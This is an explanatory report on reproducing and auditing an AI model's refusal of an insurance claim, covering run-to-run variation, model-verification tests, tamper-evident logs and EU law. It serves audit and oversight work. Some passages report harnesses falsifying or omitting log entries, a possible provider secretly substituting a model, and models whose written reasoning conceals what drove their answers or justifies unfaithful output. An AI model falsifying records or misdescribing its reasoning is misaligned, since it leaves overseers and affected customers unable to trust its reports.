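A model adds up many numbers for each token, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order depends partly on how busy the server is, because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch and the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, this is the main reason hosted models' answers vary at temperature 0. The company's researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace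 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Such tiny errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that answers to multiple-choice medical questions mostly stayed the same until the accumulated error passed a threshold, after which they changed much more often. Clear-cut claims will therefore probably come out the same way each time, but borderline ones, which are a likely source of complaints, may not.

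Hardware affects the rounding too. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. If the supplier has moved to newer processors since May, the same model may assess the claim differently.

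The supplier may also have reworded the model's standing instructions, or the insurer may have replaced the contract documents that the model searches. The search can return different passages even when the documents have not changed. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, rebuilt an index from identical data with the default settings of Elasticsearch, a common search program. The top results changed for 3 of 33 queries. In a keyword index, adding a document and then deleting it changed the scores for all 33 queries but changed the top results for only one.

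Finally, the model may have changed. Between 4 and 8 October 2026, Suzuki requested Gemini 3.5 Flash through Google's Gemini API and received answers from that model. On 13 October, requests using the same name returned answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash, while another Google platform still served Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google had announced the switch in its release notes, but a handler who missed the notice and did not check the version in the response would have tested the wrong model.

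Some changes are accidental. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Anyone who re-ran an affected request after the repair would probably have seen nothing wrong. Providers also retire hosted models on a few months' notice, so if a customer complains late, the handler may have no model to re-run.

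### Suzuki's test of 14 commercial deployments

Suzuki measured this variation on a task that resembles claims assessment. The model received public documents about a blood glucose meter, along with one requirement from US Food and Drug Administration guidance. It had to label the requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason, and quote the passages it relied on.

The study covered 14 commercial deployments, made up of seven models each reached through two routes. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each deployment five times on each of two consecutive days, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed wherever the service accepted them. Eight deployments rejected temperature 0, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it.

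Every deployment gave different outputs for at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which something changed. In each pair, the first number is for the developer's own interface and the second is for a cloud platform.

| Model | Label, first day | Cited passages, first day | Whole output, first day | Label, over both days |
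|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 | 1 / 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 | 4 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 | 14 / 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 | 16 / 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 | 9 / 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 | 22 / 27 |

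One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same request five times on the same day and gave all three possible labels. In one run, it cited precision studies with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another, it cited interference studies in which each meter made only two measurements and answered "Not satisfied". In the other three, it answered "Cannot determine".

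In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the label did. A re-run by the insurer's handler might therefore repeat the refusal but cite a different page of the contract. If the handler quotes that page to the customer as the reason for the decision in May, the explanation may be wrong.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, through both routes. Between the first day and the second, the label changed for one prompt through one route and for two prompts through the other. Testing on only one day would have shown no changes.

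Most of the variation in labels came from a minority of prompts. With GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure platform, two runs of the same prompt gave different labels 13.7% of the time on average. But 52 of the 70 prompts kept the same label throughout the first day, so on the other 18, two runs disagreed about half the time. The average is therefore a poor predictor of whether the label for a particular claim will change, and a handler has to repeat that request to find out.

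Suzuki also tested whether less reasoning or shorter prompts would make the output more repeatable. With reasoning at its minimum, seven of the eight deployments that allowed less reasoning changed labels on more prompts than before. Much shorter prompts, containing only six retrieved passages, made three deployments fully repeatable within a day, but nine others still changed their output on nearly every prompt.

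Suzuki did not measure accuracy, so a deployment that gave the same label ten times may have been wrong every time, and the results are not a ranking of the models. Five runs are also too few to establish stability. If a label had a 45% chance of changing on each run, all five runs would still agree about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

### Making a system repeatable

As a control, Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, on one of the company's own servers. The software used batch-invariant calculation, which adds numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. The model produced 700 outputs over two days, and all outputs for the same prompt were identical to the last character.

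Suzuki then sent the prompts from eight senders at once, because a server that handles one request at a time might give stable outputs even without batch invariance. The outputs still matched with batch invariance on, but with it off, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on five. Batch invariance lengthened the run by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes.

Suzuki's employer sells the system that includes this server, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results. But the finding about batches agrees with that of Thinking Machines, where batch-invariant calculation reduced the 80 different answers about Feynman to one. The same method increased the time for a separate test of 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

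The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second because the whole batch had to use the slower method. They propose generating the text at full speed, recalculating it in a fixed order, and going back to the last matching token whenever the two versions differ. Only requests that need repeatable answers require this extra work, so an insurer might use it for refusals alone.

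Repeatability also depends on the hardware. Suzuki ran a complete system, from reading scanned pages to recording the result, on 776 combinations of device and requirement. The results were identical when the run was interrupted, when the order changed, and when another machine with the same model of processor was used. On a different model of processor, 34 of the 776 labels changed. An insurer that wants to repeat old assessments exactly would have to keep the old hardware as well as the old software.

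### Testing which model ran

The handler may also doubt that the supplier used the model named in its contract. One way to check is to compare many answers from the supplier's service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes how to test whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, which the tester ranks against many from the trusted copy.

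Such tests can miss a provider that cheats only some of the time. In an experiment reported in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), one test did no better than chance when the provider substituted another model for 20% of requests. Honest providers can also fail, because different serving software can make the same model look like two different models. Even a reliable pass would apply to the service over many requests, so the supplier could still have used another model for this claim.

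In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead monitor a service over time. They request a single token and record the probabilities it reports, which vary slightly between runs. A shift in their average reveals a change in the model, even one as small as a single step of further training. The method costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones, but it works here only if somebody was already using it in May. Chauvin and colleagues say that model updates mostly go unmonitored.

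Someone who holds the model's weights can check a recorded output directly. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the verifier feeds the request and the recorded output into a trusted copy of the model. For each position in the output, the copy uses the provider's random seed to calculate the token it would have produced, given the request and the recorded text before that position. If the provider ran the model as claimed, more than 98% of the tokens match.

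A slightly altered model can also match on more than 95% of tokens, so the verifier has to measure the size of the mismatches over a longer text. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model with weights compressed to 4 bits, but detecting subtler changes took thousands. A single refusal letter may be too short to detect those subtler changes.

The 98% is compatible with Suzuki's results, in which eight of the 14 deployments failed to repeat their whole output on any of the 70 prompts. Karvonen and colleagues return to the recorded text after every mismatch, so one different token counts as one mismatch. In an ordinary re-run, the model continues from the different token and the rest of the text can change. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, a 100-token answer would match in full only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). When Gond and colleagues repeated 350 requests, many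 answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but most of them diverged quickly after the first difference.

The shared seed also removes nearly all the randomness from the choice of tokens, but most of Suzuki's deployments ran with randomness that customers could not turn off. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a 98% match for a system that rarely writes the same letter twice in deployment.

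Only someone with the weights can regenerate an output in this way. Outsiders can do it for open models, but for a closed one the insurer would have to rely on the developer, whom it could ask for a series of random checks. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calculates how much such checks can show with the same formula that applied to the auditors' sample, so 300 passes would again leave room for a failure rate of up to 1%. Zhou also found a 5.8-fold difference in repeatability among nine models at seven providers, so the checker needs to set a separate tolerance for each model.

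A provider can also save compressed traces of the model's internal calculations, which expose some changes within two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the right model afterwards, and obtain a perfect trace.

Cryptographic proofs are stricter. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof that ties an output to particular weights and a particular seed. The verifier rejects a proof made for other weights before doing any heavy computation. Such proofs have taken a lot of computation to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model. Regeneration and proofs can both test a single output, but only if someone saved that output.

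### What a re-run can show

The handler can repeat the request to find out how often the present system refuses this claim. At the list prices in Suzuki's study, 100 runs would cost between about 30 cents and $31, depending on the model. The handler should spread them over several days. If 97 of the 100 runs refuse the claim, the present system refuses it consistently. If only 55 do, the result depends heavily on chance, which is a good reason to have a person decide the claim afresh. If 59 runs in a row give the same result, the chance of a different answer is unlikely to be above 5%.

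The handler can also test whether a detail affects the system's output. If the system refuses the claim in 48 of 50 runs with the handwritten invoice, but in only 10 of 50 with a typed copy, the handwriting almost certainly affects the result. One run of each would show very little, because the answer might have changed anyway. On a fully repeatable system, one run of each would be enough to show that the handwriting changed the output, though it may have done so only because the decision was already close.

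None of these runs can establish what the model returned on 14 May. Even if the model refused in all 100 runs, that would make an earlier refusal likely only if the configuration was the same, and the reasons could still have been different. The exception is a fully repeatable system, which would reproduce the original output if the insurer had the exact input and configuration from May, including the hardware.

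A re-run can also mislead. Suppose the faulty update of 10 to 18 May cut off page 12 of the customer's papers, and the supplier has since fixed the fault. In a November re-run, the model would receive page 12 and might approve the claim. The handler could then wrongly conclude that the model had also approved the claim in May and that an officer had overruled it. The model had actually refused the claim in May, without receiving page 12.

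## Recording a single use and testing the record

A use record is information that an organisation saves about one use at the time it happens. A record from 14 May could show what the model returned that day, which a re-run in November cannot recover. For the disputed refusal, the record would need the following entries.

| Entry | What it would hold for 14 May | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
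| Time | When the request, output, review and letter each occurred | Which contract, rule and model version applied? |
| Requester | The person or program that sent the claim to the model | Was AI used, and who started it? |
| Exact input | The instructions and papers as the model received them | What did it receive? |
| Retrieved material | The contract clauses and earlier claims that a search returned | Did it work from the right documents? |
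| Configuration | Model version, settings, tools and index version | Which model and configuration? |
| Output | The text before anyone edited it | What did it return? |
| Checks | Each automatic check and its result | Did the required check run? |
| Human action | Who opened which documents, when, and what they decided | Did a person review it? |
| Rule applied | The contract exclusion, and why it fits this claim | Was the output right? |
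| Route of challenge | Where the customer can object, and by when | How can the customer contest it? |

Saving only the request and the answer leaves most of the table empty. A newsletter column from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls such a pair a transcript. Its example is an AI office assistant that correctly answers a question about executives' pay, using data that the person asking had no right to see. The failure would show up only in the list of retrieved material and the result of the access check, which the transcript leaves out.

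The insurer also has to save the papers as the model received them. If it kept only the customer's originals, the complaints handler would find page 12 in the file and might never learn that the faulty update had cut it from the model's copy.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, to work out what to record. A judge reviewing such a decision generally asks whether the body reached it properly, for example whether it considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the decision was right. Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions in any sector. At each stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its results, they ask who may have to explain themselves and to whom. They call a process "reviewable" if it keeps the evidence for those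 explanations.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording the inputs, outputs, versions, times and errors for each use, along with what staff saw on the screen and what people did. The record has to show what happened, because daily practice often departs from written procedure. If the insurer's software automatically prints "reviewed by a claims officer" on every refusal, that line only repeats the policy. But they also warn against saving everything, because of storage and privacy concerns and because a reader may be unable to find the relevant entry.

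### What makes a record sufficient

Brandes calls the record of a decision sufficient if it is true and if someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell what it can be relied on for, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The table applies the questions to the insurer's refusal, and its last column gives results from a test on real records.

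| Question | Possible answer for the refusal | Full answers in 25 real statements |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The customer says that the contract covers her burst pipe | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | The invoice does not say when the leak began | 0 |
| What material did the decider consider? | The claim form, invoice, photographs and contract | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | The model proposed a refusal and a named officer approved it | 25 |
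| Which rule applied, and how? | The exclusion for gradual damage, because the photographs show old stains | 7 |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | A full refusal, for this claim only | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | That the customer was dishonest | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No plumber's report shows that the pipe burst suddenly | 1 |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, except for the officer's judgement of the photographs | 0 |
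| How can someone challenge it? | By writing to the complaints team | 0 |

The real records were online platforms' statements of their reasons for removing content or restricting accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give these statements to users and to send a version without personal data to a public database. Brandes drew one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and national marketplaces. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked the grades.

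Every statement included the platform and the restriction, which have dedicated fields in the database. But 18 of the 25 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. Under a stricter reading, which accepted only facts about the particular item, the three counts of seven in the table each fall to one. That one statement concerned a browser extension that requested two permissions it did not use.

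The zero for challenges may not be the platforms' fault. The law requires information about appeals in the notice to the user, which Brandes did not examine, and the public database has no field for it. The insurer could have the same problem if its letter explains how to complain but its claims file does not include the letter.

A required field can also contain nothing useful. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts it relied on. Another admitted that it copied the date of its decision into the field for the date of the content because it could not upload the statement otherwise.

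Brandes therefore separates four properties of a record:

- *Conformance* means that the record has the right form, which software can check.
- *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which takes a reader to judge.
- *Fidelity* means that the record is true, which takes evidence from outside it.
- *Merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but it can be a record of a wrong decision.

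Brandes had earlier designed a format for decision records. To show how little conformance to it guarantees, Brandes emptied as many fields as its validation software would allow. All 19 fields that answer the ten questions could be blank. Brandes then wrote stricter checks and invented two records that passed them all. The first falsely reported a divided decision as unanimous, which a reader could discover only from another record. The second was truthful but misapplied a rule for changes made after a clinical trial had begun, since the record listed a starting date later than the change. A careful reader could find that mistake from the record alone.

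The insurer's handler could find a similar error. If the record cites an exclusion for damage before 1 March but lists an invoice for damage on 3 April, the exclusion does not justify refusing the claim.

The timing of the record also matters. American courts judge a public agency by "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action", and distrust reasons it supplies later. That rule does not bind a private insurer, but the same concern applies. If an officer first writes down the reasons in November, after the complaint, nobody can tell from the document whether they were the officer's reasons in May.

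### Testing a claim against records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows how to test a statement such as a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because it names no policy, period or records. The firm and its auditor have to settle four things before either looks at the evidence.

| To fix in advance | In the example |
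|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the file |
| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's own log; the log of the server that issues permissions; the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass |
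| Decision rule | *Contradicted* if the records establish one violation; *supported* if they cover every such email and each one complied; otherwise *undecidable* |

The auditor first examines the agent's settings, which allow it to email any address and include an approval step but do not show what it sent in March. The auditor cannot determine from the settings alone whether the claim is true, and could not do so from only a model card or the text of P-7 either.

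On 4 March the agent emailed a document and named a permission in its log. The server had logged that a user called Alvarez approved that permission at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The three separately written records agree, so this email complied, but the auditor would have to check every other email in March the same way before calling the claim supported.

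On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat window but lists no permission. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no permission covering the email, so this one email contradicts the claim about the whole month.

For another email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A permission may have existed, but no record of it survives, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues say that reporting a violation would be an error, and that the lost log should be reported separately as a failing.

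The gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three, although all the log's signatures are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to determine which happened.

The click on 6 March does not count as approval, because the agent's own software wrote the entry, which shows only that somebody using Alvarez's account confirmed something. The window might have displayed a different recipient or an earlier version of the file. Zhao and colleagues quote a draft internet standard on agents' permissions, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The permission in P-7 is stronger evidence because a separate server issues it for a named recipient and file.

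Zhao and colleagues argue that asking people to confirm every email individually may encourage them to click without thinking, whereas one permission for a listed batch of documents can still be checked. They invented the records in this case for teaching and have not tested the method on a real agent.

### Why a signed log can still be incomplete

Suppliers often offer a "tamper-proof" log as proof of what happened. Such logs usually rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data and that changes if anyone alters the data. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

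*hash of entry 3 = fingerprint of (hash of entry 2 + contents of entry 3)*

If someone edits entry 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Whoever runs the log could recalculate every later hash, so an outside party should keep a copy of the latest hash. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the entries.

These methods protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries. A log is complete if it contains every event it should. Zhao and colleagues prove that integrity cannot establish completeness by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log and its valid signatures are the same in both histories, so no test that reads only this log can distinguish them.

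In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in working software. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass a model's instructions to its tools and record what happened. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check, but a log kept outside the harness exposed the falsification in each one.

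Records can also lose events when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model asks for several tools at once, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of its 28 runs had gaps for this or one other reason, and each of those records looked complete. Across the five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

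Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records. Panels of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. An AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues detected alterations by comparing the harness's record with a second one that the harness did not write. They logged events with a separate program, placed where the harness has to send messages to the model and act on its surroundings. An event that appears only in this outside log is one that the harness left out, and an event that appears only in the harness's record may be invented. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations in new records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

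The second record can also miss some changes. If a harness changes a failed test to a pass before the model receives the result, the outside log of messages contains the same false result. Dai and colleagues caught this only because they had also logged whether each process succeeded. Because an operator who controls both logs could rewrite both, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that they matched the logged calls exactly. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the results may differ for longer work. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

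### The insurer's refusal

Suppose the insurer replies to its customer that an officer reviewed the refusal of her claim. Its policy does not define "review", so the handler first decides that it means an officer opened her papers and the contract before the letter went out. The statement covers only this refusal. The supplier's claims software writes the approval log. The insurer's IT department runs the document store, which logs every time somebody opens a file.

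The access log supports the claim if it shows that the approving officer opened both documents beforehand, and contradicts the claim if it is complete and shows that nobody did. Otherwise, the claim can't be decided either way.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and the annual audit | Undecidable | Neither records what happened to this claim |
| An approval at 10:41, and no access log | Undecidable | The officer may have clicked without opening anything |
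| An approval at 10:41, and the same officer opened the papers and contract at 10:29 | Supported | Two separately written records agree |
| An approval at 10:41, and a complete access log in which nobody opened the papers | Contradicted | An opening would have left an entry |
| An approval at 10:41, but the insurer deleted May's access log in August | Undecidable | The missing entry may have existed |

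The fourth verdict depends on the document store being the only place where officers can read the papers. If the claims software also displays them, an empty access log shows nothing by itself.

The insurer needs much more evidence to support the broader claim that a person reviews every refusal. It needs an independent list of all refusals, such as the log of the company that prints and posts its letters. If that company posted 163 refusals on 14 May but the claims software lists 160, three letters may have bypassed the approval screen, or the software may have lost three entries.

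When the verdict is undecidable, the insurer can still have someone review the claim now. The customer would then get a proper review, although nobody would know whether she had one in May.

### Storing the record before acting

A log can also lose entries in an ordinary crash. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, imagines an agent that asks whether it may refund 450 dollars, receives permission and pays. A moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The hash chain still verifies after the restart because only entries at its end are missing, and nothing shows who authorised the refund.

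One remedy is to store the record first. In the system that Shaw built and tested, the software that approves an agent's actions saves each decision to disk before it answers, and returns an error if it cannot. The organisation chooses whether the agent then refrains from acting ("fail-closed") or acts anyway and leaves a marker that no decision was available ("fail-open").

Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as killing the database or filling its disk, while the system handled about 156,000 requests. Every decision that a client received was in the log exactly once. To check that the test could detect a loss, Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were on disk. Crashes now lost seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one loss in each of five runs. Every hash chain still passed verification.

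*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) adds a signed receipt, returned to whoever sent the request, that identifies the stored record and specifies whether the computer had finished saving it. If the insurer had attached such a receipt to its letter, the customer could demand the matching record in November, and the insurer could not plausibly deny having made one. The receipt would not prove that the model ran or stop a dishonest signer from keeping two versions of the log.

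Waiting for the disk slows the software down. Beshane measured about 27,000 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds, when the software did not wait. When it did, the rate fell to about 242 a second and the delay rose to 16 milliseconds. In Shaw's system, storing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second before delays grew too long. Signing and chaining take very little time by comparison. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

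None of this would slow the insurer noticeably. It assesses about 800 claims each working day, and Shaw's system could record that many decisions in 14 seconds.

The more serious drawback is that work stops when the system cannot write records. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a full set of safeguards cut an agent's output to about a seventh of the fail-open rate, and some actions stayed unresolved because the software could not write the evidence. Failing closed suits the insurer, whose refusal letters can wait an hour for a database to recover, but it would suit an emergency service much less.

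A stored decision also does not prove that anything followed from it. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer although the log held a decision for each, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes separate records for the decision, the instruction, the action and its observed effect. For the insurer, these would be the decision to refuse, the order to print the letter, its posting and its arrival. Abak also points out that someone with a valid key can sign a false report.

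Most of these proposals are prototypes that only their authors have tested. Shaw wrote both the system and the program that checked it, and ran them on one laptop. Beshane used one computer and one simple policy, and Abak describes AIREP as experimental. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed permissions with an audit trail, aims to record every call but has only a plan for testing this. Some existing tools offer weaker guarantees. According to Shaw, the policy engine Open Policy Agent discards its oldest log entries when its memory buffer is full. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier what its software does when it cannot write to the log.

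### What the reviewer understood

Even a perfect record of the officer's actions does not show what she was thinking. The access log may show that she had the papers open for 12 minutes, but she could have been on the telephone instead of reading them. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their own example, where even a valid permission does not show what Alvarez understood or intended.

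Written reasons help somewhat. If the officer noted that the plumber's invoice on page 9 mentions old corrosion, she probably read page 9, unless the model's output also mentioned the corrosion. The handler can compare her note with the saved output to see whether she added anything of her own.

### Why the model answered as it did

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a use record can include this text, known as a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning faithful only if it identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the result. Their review of earlier experiments shows that it often does not, so the recorded reasoning should not be assumed to show what caused the answer.

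In one kind of experiment, researchers add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

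Models can also misdescribe a method that works. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Similar gaps appear in decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for unmentioned influences on models' decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. In the hiring task, some details of an application significantly changed the decisions, although the models' reasoning did not mention them. So even though the saved reasoning doesn't mention the customer's postcode or surname, her handler can't rule out that one of them mattered.

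Reasoning that does discuss a departure from instructions can mislead in another way. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests of whether models stayed faithful to a source document. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 81.3% of cases. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure. A Claude Sonnet model more often justified its departure, and in 65.1% of cases it argued that the source was misinformation before producing an unfaithful answer. Someone reading Claude's reasoning without the original instruction might find it responsible and miss that the model had not done the task.

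The evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that the hint experiments can overstate the problem, and the two models in those figures date from early 2025. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, but also that models can keep writing long after reaching an answer. Adding up a claim's 30 invoices may require written working, while a model might apply a standard exclusion at once and write the reasons afterwards.

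Barez and colleagues still recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, with separate tests before anyone treats them as explanations. For the insurer, the saved reasoning is good evidence of what the officer had in front of her. It also includes an exclusion that someone can check against the contract. If the exclusion applies, the refusal may be justified whatever led the model to it.

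The model's actual reasons matter more if the customer alleges that it treated her worse because of her surname. The handler could use the saved input to repeat the test of the handwritten invoice, this time changing only the surname. A clear difference in the results would be a serious finding about the system, but it would not prove that her surname decided the result on 14 May.

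## Getting the record from whoever holds it

Even if somebody recorded the whole use on 14 May, including which pages the officer opened, the customer has none of that record. She has her contract, her own copies of the papers and the refusal letter. Three companies hold the rest, and she has a contract with only one of them.

| Holder | What it may have about 14 May | Why the customer may not get it |
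|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The request and answer that passed through its servers, if it keeps them | It deals with the supplier and probably can't tell whose claim it was |
| Software supplier | The papers as the model received them, the configuration, the unedited output and the approval log | Its contract is with the insurer and may forbid disclosure |
| Insurer | The original papers, the document store's access log and the officer's notes | It is the other side in the dispute |
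| Customer | Her copies, the letter, and proof of when she sent her papers | She has these already |

The insurer's complaints handler has a milder form of the same problem, because the supplier holds the exact input and the unedited output. The handler's access to them depends on the supply contract, which the insurer may have signed without considering complaints. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate rights to their own scoring data before they buy an AI hiring tool, and to agree what the vendor must do in a lawsuit. An insurer should also agree how long the supplier keeps its logs.

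Some legal rights give a person the record itself, but others give only an explanation or a list of reasons, which the organisation may write long after the event.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

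These duties cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, but the Act sets minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include who verified a match. For other systems, a log of times and error codes might be enough, although it would not contain the output. None of the three articles gives the person affected a right to see the log, though regulators can ask the provider for it.

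The duties also do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. According to the law firm Cooley, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Cooley adds that systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Some older systems may therefore never have to keep these logs.

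Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

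Article 86 keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the logging duties, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates.

Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in a postponed section. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A claimant could reply that anyone can already check whether a system is on the list in Annex III. The claimant's reading seems better, since lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 and did not, but a court may have to decide. If the claimant is right, for 16 months deployers will owe explanations of decisions for which the Act did not yet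 require them to keep logs.

None of this helps the insurer's customer, because the insurer refused her claim in May, before Article 86 applied. The only insurance uses Annex III covers are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, so it also excludes a claim for a burst pipe under a home policy.

### Access under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to her, because it applies to personal data whatever the level of risk. Under Article 15, she can ask the insurer for a copy of the data it holds about her, and the insurer must normally respond within a month. The model's assessment of her claim is data about her, and the officer's notes on it probably are too. The insurer has to answer the request even if the supplier stores these records on its behalf.

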